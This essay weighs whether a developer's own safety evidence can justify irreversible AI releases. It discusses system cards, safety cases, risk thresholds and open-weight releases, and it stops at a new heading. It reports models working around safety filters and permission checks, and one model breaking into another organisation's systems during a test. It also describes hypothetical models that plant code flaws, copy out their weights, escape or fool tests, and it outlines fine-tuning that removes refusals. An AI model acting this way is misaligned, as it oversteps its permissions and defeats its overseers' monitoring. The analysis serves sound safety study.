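# Whether an AI developer's own safety evidence can justify an irreversible deployment

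## How a developer decides to release a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each decides when a model is safe enough to put to use, relying largely on its own tests. Putting a model to use is called deployment, and it usually happens in two stages. The company's staff first use the model to work on code, data and research (internal deployment), and customers and the public get access later (external deployment).

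A deployment is irreversible if the developer could not undo its important effects in time should the model prove dangerous. A company can often recall or repair an ordinary product that it misjudged, but once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot take back the copies that others have made. Whether the developer's own evidence can justify an irreversible deployment depends partly on how good the evidence is and partly on who has the right to act on it. Both questions arise in an ordinary release.

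### From training to release

The release of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 is a fairly typical case, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers most of the steps. Anthropic trained the model on public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then trained the model further, aiming for an assistant whose behaviour would match the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

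Along the way, staff saved copies of the model, or "snapshots", and tested several of them. They also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a virology test even if it knows the answers. Anthropic therefore took several of its weapons-related scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, though it still refused occasionally. For its final judgement, Anthropic looked at the version it meant to release and the trend across earlier snapshots.

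The tests covered seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills and the model's welfare. The safety of a release depends mostly on what the model could do if someone misused it, what it tends to do on its own, and whether its safeguards work.

The biology results illustrate how such evidence leads to a decision. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for notable capability. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. From this and much other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model could perhaps help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and applied the protections for that level of capability. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could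 not replace the few world-leading specialists whom a new kind of weapon would require. People at the company reached both conclusions by weighing the scores, without a formula.

Anthropic assessed misalignment, a model's tendency to act on aims its developer did not intend, using evidence that included an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitoring of its use inside the company. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs showed the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks. Anthropic interpreted these as attempts to finish the user's task and found no sign of an independent goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low".

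Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside testers also examined the model. They included METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic considered outside results when making its launch decision.

The company then usually chooses something between unrestricted release and no release. Anthropic released this model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, with filters that blocked risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser filters and was limited to vetted users. Anthropic had done much the same in June. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model would answer queries on certain topics, and that the company had tuned the filters conservatively to release "both safely and quickly". The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's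 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that the company used the two-tier arrangement again in November.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main role in approving deployments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with carrying out the policy. The officer approves deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments. For the company's periodic report on all its models, in-house experts write a draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, receive the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the company's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models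 pose anyway.

Anthropic publishes an announcement and a system card of about 200 pages on the day of release. Every three to six months it also publishes the report on all the models, with some passages removed. It commits to disclosing each removal and showing the full text to at least 200 employees. It must commission a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the removals are so large that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The trustees can ask for a review in other cases.

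### Safety framework, safety case and risk report

The reasoning behind a decision to release a model appears in three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Eleven other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

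METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the main provisions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models even during development. Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting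 a deployment.

Much hangs on the word "sufficiently". A framework commits a company to reducing the risk, but someone still has to argue that this particular model, with these particular safeguards, is safe enough. That argument is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case has four parts:

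- the scope, meaning the system and the conditions of its use;
- the objectives it must meet;
- the arguments that it meets them;
- the evidence for those arguments.

The developer must show that the system is safe, because reviewers start by assuming it is unsafe. The developer writes a safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. They add that the case must show that the developer follows a framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

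The closest thing to a safety case in the public record, though not called one, is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report together with an internal review and one by METR. The company's framework at the time required an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it wrote up the sabotage argument anyway.

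By then the argument rested on four claims:

1. Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, make a hidden dangerous goal unlikely.
2. The tests found no such goal.
3. The model is not capable enough to have undermined those tests.
4. Its ability to reason without leaving a readable trace, and to carry out long tasks, is limited.

The argument depends heavily on the third claim, because a model that could recognise and fool the tests would produce the same clean results whether or not it was safe. Anthropic then described its monitoring and security, and examined eight routes by which a model might still do harm, such as corrupting its successors' training data.

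This version of the argument is one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first that the company published under its current framework. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models and safeguards. It covers all of the company's activities, including models that only its own staff use, whereas a system card covers a single release. Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible", from automated research "very low", from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and from novel ones of either kind "low", with substantial uncertainty. For each, it considered both the risk that its models add to the existing risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

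A developer's risk ratings can change. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, after recent cybersecurity incidents, and had no plan to release a stronger internal model it called "Model 2". Outsiders also write risk assessments, such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

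Anthropic supplies much of the public record on these decisions because it has published long risk reports and outside reviews of them. This does not imply that its case is weaker than that of a company that publishes less. Disclosure gives critics material, and a developer that stays silent may have the same faults or worse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of publishing such reports but came round to it because the August report contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal.

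### Believing a model safe and being entitled to release it

Suppose a chemist has excellent grounds to believe that a new compound is harmless. The belief is reasonable, but it doesn't give the chemist the right to pour the compound into a town's reservoir, because the townspeople would suffer if the belief were false and nobody has asked them. Conversely, a council with full authority over the reservoir might approve the compound on the basis of a worthless test.

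A developer deciding whether to release a frontier model faces two questions. The first is whether the evidence supports the belief that the model is safe, which depends on tests, arguments and probabilities. The second is whether the developer has the authority to act on that belief when others bear the risk, and better tests alone do not settle it. Established risk management already partly separates these questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

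At present a developer may both estimate a model's risks and decide whether the benefits of releasing it justify them. In its February risk report, Anthropic estimated the risks, weighed the costs and benefits to society, and concluded that its development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. But Anthropic writes in its framework that the best arrangement is likely one in which third parties determine which safety arguments are adequate.

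### The argument for relying on the developer

Put as simply as possible, the case for letting a developer proceed on its own evidence runs as follows.

- (A) An irreversible deployment is justified only if there is sufficient evidence beforehand that the probability of catastrophe lies below a threshold.
- (B) The developer's internal evidence is sufficient to show this.
- (C) Others can rely on the developer's selection and reading of that evidence.
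- (D) So the developer may deploy.

Premise A is appealing because a company making an irreversible deployment can't fix mistakes it discovers after release, so it needs assurance of safety beforehand. But the premise needs a definition of catastrophe and a threshold for acceptable risk, and neither is settled. Buhl and colleagues refer to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Anthropic's framework refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. It is also unclear how a risk rating of "low" compares with a limit of one in ten million per year.

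B and C can fail independently. B is false if a developer's tests are too weak to establish a very small probability, even if the developer is candid. Anthropic noted, for example, that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. C can fail even if the tests are good, because the developer's choices about which tests to run, which results to publish or how to interpret them might skew its public account.

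There is a real case for relying on a developer's own safety evidence. The developer knows its model better than anyone, has the staff and computing power to study it, and sometimes publishes unflattering results. Yet informed people can interpret the same evidence differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers without METR's access can't easily settle such disagreements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

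Even if all three premises are true, D does not strictly follow. Premise A states a condition that a deployment must meet, but a deployment could meet it and still be impermissible. D also requires assuming that a sufficiently small risk makes the release acceptable, and that the developer has the standing to impose that risk on people who have not agreed to it. Safety tests have no bearing on whether the developer has that standing.

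## What makes a deployment irreversible

Premise A applies only to irreversible deployments. Whether a developer could undo its mistakes depends on four questions:

1. Can the developer recall the model, so that nobody else holds a copy?
2. Can it cut off access, so that nobody can go on using the model?
3. Can anyone undo the effects that the model has already had?
4. Is there time to notice a problem and act before the harm becomes permanent?

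Recalling a model or cutting off access prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. For any remedy to work, the developer must notice the problem and respond before the harm becomes permanent. Being able to shut a model down in a minute helps little if the developer takes six months to notice the problem.

All four answers are matters of degree. A shutdown may disrupt almost nothing, or it may cripple a hospital. A bank can usually refund stolen money, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. The answers can also differ between effects of the same deployment. If a model flatters its users, the developer can stop most of the damage by retraining it, but retraining can't take back weapon-making instructions that the same model has already given someone.

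### Models on the company's own computers

Most frontier models run on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. This is the most reversible way to release a model, because the developer controls every copy and can tighten the filters or withdraw the model at any time, though it can't undo the effects of past answers.

The weak point in reversing a deployment is usually time, because the developer may not discover a problem for months. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic discovered this in August, after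 holding the record of the incident for seven months. Its earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed the set of transcripts that contained this one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another, longer gap, in which filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap may well have done no harm, since contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But if a contractor had got such help from the model, turning the filters on later would not have removed the information from their possession.

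A developer can also notice a problem but lack the time to fix it. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

A hosted model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital uses one to decide which patients a doctor should see first. In the first month, the nurses who used to do this are still there, and the hospital could go back to the old arrangement the same day. Three years later they have left, nobody has trained replacements, and a sudden shutdown would endanger patients. The developer can still cut off access, but it has a strong reason not to. The deployment became harder to reverse without anyone making a new decision that a safety review could have examined.

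### Published and stolen weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall them or control who has access to them. Anyone can download the weights, copy them and run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a well-documented example of an irreversible deployment. The company had planned to publish an open-weight model early that summer, but in June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release until later in the summer because the researchers wanted more time. In July, days before the planned launch, he postponed it again for further safety tests, explaining that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

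Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor measure of the danger, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

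The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. Next, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, using the methods OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. The biology version learned to search the web and practised on expert questions and on laboratory protocols to which another model had added errors. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

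The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other internal tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model that also had web access. The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. No model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated computer networks without hints.

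OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after the hostile training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues made a serious attempt to measure the right thing. They did not give the rival open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Other biases could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack. OpenAI also had little room for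 error in biology, where it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product launched in July, as High.

I think the larger difficulty is how long the estimate has to hold.

OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss using the training methods of August 2025, but the weights will still be available when methods are better and computing is cheaper. If someone invents a new attack on a hosted model, the developer can test for it and change the filters. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had to account for every later technique before release, which no test carried out in one summer could do.

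Because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release, Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to marginal risk, the danger gpt-oss would add to that of existing models. This is reasonable when equally capable weights are already public, since withholding another set would protect few people. But they also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to High or Critical levels without any single release standing out. Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, and nobody can reverse any of them. They thought even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, and that developers would then probably need new ways to keep releases safe, such as stopping users from retraining a model for harmful tasks.

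Some hosted models have since come close to that point. Anthropic relied on filters and restricted access to contain the risk that Mythos 5.1 would help someone make a known weapon. A developer that published the weights of a comparable model could not rely on either safeguard.

Stolen weights are much like published ones, except that a thief may not share them, so fewer people can misuse the model, and the police might in principle recover them. But the developer may not know about the theft, and a thief is more likely than the average downloader to have a harmful use in mind. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists the storage of a model among the possible sources of catastrophic risk and classes the theft of weights as a critical safety incident, which implies that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it.

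### Training and internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, concludes that training a model is much less reversible than using it internally or releasing it to the public. If a company withdraws a model from the public, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service. If its staff stop using the model, the risks of internal use end too. But if the company stops training, the weights it has already produced remain, and someone may steal them unless security is strong.

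METR's comparison is somewhat uneven. A developer could delete the weights, though few would want to delete something so expensive. If nobody had copied them, deletion would end the risk of theft as surely as a shutdown ends misuse by customers. The comparison also leaves out the lasting effects of use. Elsewhere in the same piece, METR warns that an AI agent inside a company might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Shutting the agent down later would undo neither.

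Still, METR's argument matters for when developers gather evidence. By the time a developer can test a finished model, it has already created something that others might steal. Before training, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. METR therefore recommends that developers forecast capabilities, avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

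Internal use is hardest to undo when a model helps build its successor. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company's staff also used the unreleased Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering. If Anthropic learned that Model 2 had been planting flaws in its work, it could shut the model down at once, but it would still have to find the flaws among many sound contributions, remove them, and perhaps retrain any model that had learned from them. If Model 2's successor had already helped build another model, Anthropic would have to check that one too.

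Yet developers have less evidence before internal use than before a public release. Anthropic now reviews a model before its staff start using it, and it began by trying Model 2 in a few settings with better controls. thezvi welcomes the review but notes that it is much shorter than the one before public release, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies largely on tests of earlier snapshots. Much of the best evidence about a model comes from watching people use it, so a developer has to begin internal use partly to find out whether internal use is safe.

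### Anthropic's two kinds of threat

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic applies the word "irreversible" to threats rather than to deployments. It distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats when discussing misalignment that is either known (the company has reason to think it exists) or unknown and context-dependent (it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss). Anthropic argues that it would probably contain both kinds of threat when the harm arises from internal use, and it makes the case for each separately.

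The argument about reversible threats relies on the claim that a model would probably have to make many harmful attempts to cause a catastrophe. Many of these would occur where the company monitors its models, so staff would probably detect at least one and could then limit the damage. Anthropic separately addresses the risk that a model quietly does poor work on safety research, which is harder to detect as it happens.

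Having repeated chances to catch a model is much less reassuring if the model needs to succeed only once. Anthropic narrows the irreversible threats to two: a model might copy its weights to outside computers and run there, or it might keep running inside the company without permission or supervision. Anthropic argues that its monitoring and security would probably catch either one, and that it could probably contain the result before it led to catastrophe.

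An escaped model is like stolen weights, except that the model itself may work to stay hidden. Anthropic could not recall it or cut off its access to computers elsewhere. thezvi doubts that the company can reliably prevent such escapes in future, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would have turned out well. The objection is reasonable, because evidence that an escape is unlikely does not show that the company could contain an escaped model.

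Anthropic implicitly counts corrupted training data and hidden flaws in code as reversible. They can be reversed if the company finds them before it has built too much on them. The January incident took seven months to come to light, although it occurred in a cybersecurity test and Anthropic's claim is about ordinary internal use.

Anthropic had earlier used "irreversible" in a slightly different way. The online digest *Autonomy Threat Models* describes a threat model, applied to Claude Mythos Preview, about actions leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The permanent change here is in the odds, and the catastrophe might be years away. A developer could therefore take an irreversible step and see nothing go wrong for a long time.

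### Authority that people could not take back

Sometimes a deployment is hard to reverse for social reasons. Imagine that a government gradually lets AI systems run its tax offices, courts and much of its police, and the officials who used to do this work retire. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and the law still allows ministers to take their powers back. But to use those powers, they would need people who can do the work and information that does not come from the AI systems. If they have neither, they may be unable to govern without the systems or to recognize that they should try.

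An extreme case is the possibility of "humanity losing control over civilization entirely", which Anthropic's August report, quoted by thezvi, discusses in the event that models with dangerous goals come to automate much of research. Such an outcome is hard to attribute to one deployment, because people might transfer authority through thousands of small decisions, each reversible on the day it was made.

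### Whether every release is irreversible

One objection is that every release changes something permanently, because people read the model's answers, competitors study the model, and customers rearrange their work. If that makes every release irreversible, premise A applies to all of them, and calling a release irreversible doesn't distinguish it from any other.

The definition covers only important effects that the developer could not undo in time. Surgeons treat an amputation as a different sort of decision from a plaster cast, even though the patient never gets back the six weeks spent in the cast. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 from its own servers, it could still tighten the filters the same afternoon. OpenAI gave up that ability when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Both releases had some permanent effects, but OpenAI had far fewer ways to correct a mistake, and it is reasonable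 to ask for more evidence when fewer corrections are possible.

The objection is right that there is no sharp boundary, so whoever classifies a deployment has some latitude. A developer could call a hosted release reversible because it controls the servers, while ignoring that it might need months to notice a problem or that some customers might no longer be able to manage without the model. It would be more informative to answer the four questions separately for the release's worst plausible effects and to estimate how long each remedy would take.

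## How much certainty an irreversible decision requires

Premise A needs a threshold for the probability of catastrophe. Simple arithmetic shows what the threshold depends on and why it should be much lower when the developer can't undo a mistake.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B, and that with probability p it also causes a catastrophe, a loss of L in the same units. The expected loss is p times L. On average, the release does more good than harm only if

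pL < B

so the highest acceptable value of p is B divided by L. If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the release is good (B = 1 and L = 1,000), the limit is 0.1%.

Now suppose the developer has a probability c of catching the harm and undoing it in time. The condition becomes

p(1 − c)L < B

and if c is 95%, the limit on p rises to 2%. A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous would pass this test if the developer kept it on its own servers, but would fail by a factor of ten if the developer published the weights. The irreversible release needs a probability twenty times lower.

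A developer can't assume a high value of c just because it owns the servers. Anthropic took seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems. If c is only 50%, the limit on p is 0.2%, which is little better than in the irreversible case.

B and L also have to include the effects on everyone. A company that counted only its own revenue and possible bankruptcy would set a much looser limit. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent to gain superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

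The limit applies to a single release. A hundred releases, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, carry about a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. Developers could therefore impose a large combined risk even if each of them respects the limit.

### The value of waiting

The formula compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, but a developer can usually also wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this matters for irreversible decisions. For example, a government might be unsure whether a valley is worth more as a reservoir or as a wilderness. It can leave the valley alone this year and still flood it next year, but once it floods the valley, it can't get the wilderness back. Leaving the valley alone therefore has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

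Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by investing. The firm should therefore invest only if the investment is worth more than its cost by at least the value of that option.

For an AI developer, the calculation is short. Suppose it could run one more test, which would catch an unsafe model with probability s and never raise a false alarm. The test changes the outcome only if the model is unsafe and the test catches it, which happens with probability ps. The developer then cancels the release, giving up B but avoiding L. Waiting for the test therefore gains

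ps(L − B)

minus the cost of the delay.

Suppose B is still 1 and L is still 1,000, p is 0.05% (half the limit), and s is 0.5. Releasing the model now is worth 0.5 on average, the benefit of 1 minus an expected loss of 0.5. The test would add about 0.25, so waiting is better if the delay loses less benefit than that. If the benefit builds up evenly over a year, until a better model replaces this one, the developer should be willing to wait almost three months.

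A developer can satisfy premise A and still be wrong to release the model now. It also needs to show that the drawbacks of further testing would outweigh its benefits.

Irreversibility also makes the test much more valuable. If the developer had a 95% chance of catching and undoing the harm, the same test would be worth only about 0.012, enough to justify a delay of four or five days. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could therefore first offer the model from its own servers. Many users would benefit during the delay, and the developer would learn from their use while it could still withdraw the model. It would not learn about every risk, because ordinary customers can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker with the weights could.

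False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of safe models as unsafe and the developer abandoned them, the gain in the example would fall from 0.25 to about 0.15, and at 25% it would be gone. A developer that investigated each alarm before abandoning a model would lose less of the gain.

If the model passes the test, p falls to about 0.025%, and a second test of the same quality would be worth only about 0.125. Eventually, another test isn't worth the delay. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the model passed the first test by recognising it as a test, it might pass the second in the same way.

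### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Regulators in several older industries set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from aviation and British nuclear power. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on how regulators might manage high-risk AI, cites an American nuclear limit and suggests limits for AI.

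| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 years |
| AI, illustration in *Affirmative safety* | Widespread loss of control over AI systems | 1 in 100,000 |
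| AI, Anthropic's industry recommendation | Sabotage by AI that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe | A "strong argument" that it will not happen |

These limits are hard to compare because they refer to different events and periods. At the aviation limit, an airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year would suffer such a failure about once in 330,000 years. Damage to a reactor core can occur without killing anyone outside the plant. *Affirmative safety* doesn't give a period for its limit of 1 in 100,000, and a risk of that size every day would be far worse than the same risk once per model.

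The break-even formula gives a rough limit on p for an extreme case. Suppose a release would save 1,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people. Counting only those lives, the limit would be 1 in 8 million. That is close to the limit of 1 in 10 million per year in the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, although their limit was for an event that killed at least 1,000 people.

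AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, rather than risk thresholds, which specify how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not seem to have clear risk thresholds. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the best practice among frontier companies. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a company can keep to its capability thresholds without knowing how much risk it is accepting.

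Companies also often leave out a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, partly to cover improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Each of these could make p higher than the developer estimated, and a margin matters most when the developer can't tighten the safeguards later.

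The companies' frameworks also tend to judge risks one at a time. Suppose a release carries four independent risks of the same catastrophic loss, each with a probability of 0.04%. Each is below the 0.1% limit in the earlier example, but the total probability of the loss is about 0.16%.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it sometimes chooses which threats to study by roughly estimating "expected" damages, meaning the probability of each harm times its size. At other times it reasons informally. But the passage in which it concludes that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test contains no figures, so a reader can't tell what values of p, L and B would have changed the conclusion.

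*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the lack of figures a central complaint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) would be acceptable, or gave a process for estimating that risk.

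Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests, the risk it is willing to accept, and the reasoning behind these numbers. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. They answer the objection that critics would dispute the companies' numbers by saying that allowing such disputes is largely the purpose of publishing them.

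They also object to how the frameworks handle unknown dangers. A company can list and guard against every route to disaster its staff can think of and still have no idea how much risk remains from routes nobody thought of. Several frameworks treated a model's test results as its actual abilities, when a test can only establish that a model is at least as capable as its results show.

The criticism is strong where a developer's framework calls a risk acceptable without defining "acceptable". It is partly out of date, since Anthropic has begun publishing overall risk ratings and must now explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. But Anthropic still gives the ratings in words, and whether an irreversible release is justified could depend on whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

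Collman and colleagues underrate how hard it is to produce useful numbers, though. Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds partly because a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds. But they also warn that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that current estimates are highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. If estimates improve, risk thresholds could guide those decisions more directly.

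That seems a sensible compromise for a model the company can withdraw. It seems less sensible for an irreversible release, because the company can't correct the mistake if it sets a capability threshold in the wrong place.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is too thin to show that a model is either safe or dangerous, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. A rule that lets a developer release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous leads to release, while a rule that requires the developer to first show that it is safe leads to delay.

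*Affirmative safety* defends the second rule for high-risk AI. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below the limits. The paper notes that even makers of infants' cribs often have to provide positive evidence of safety. For AI, it suggests evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies.

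The value of waiting supports this rule for irreversible releases. A developer that wrongly delays a safe model loses some of the benefit but can still release it later, whereas it can't take back a dangerous model once it has published it. The developer can also usually produce the missing evidence more easily than anyone else.

A record free of serious harm is not enough to meet the burden. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which a space shuttle broke apart after a booster rocket's seals failed. The seals had eroded on earlier flights without disaster. Feynman warned against taking comfort from this, because the erosion was a sign that the equipment wasn't working as its designers expected and that nobody fully understood why. A developer whose earlier models misbehaved without doing serious harm is in a similar position if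 it can't explain the misbehaviour.

But the burden shouldn't be impossible to meet. No amount of testing can prove that a complex system will never cause harm, so a rule requiring such proof would amount to a ban. *Affirmative safety* proposes that developers keep the risk below a limit. Whether present methods can establish the very small probabilities involved is still a hard question.

### The costs of delay

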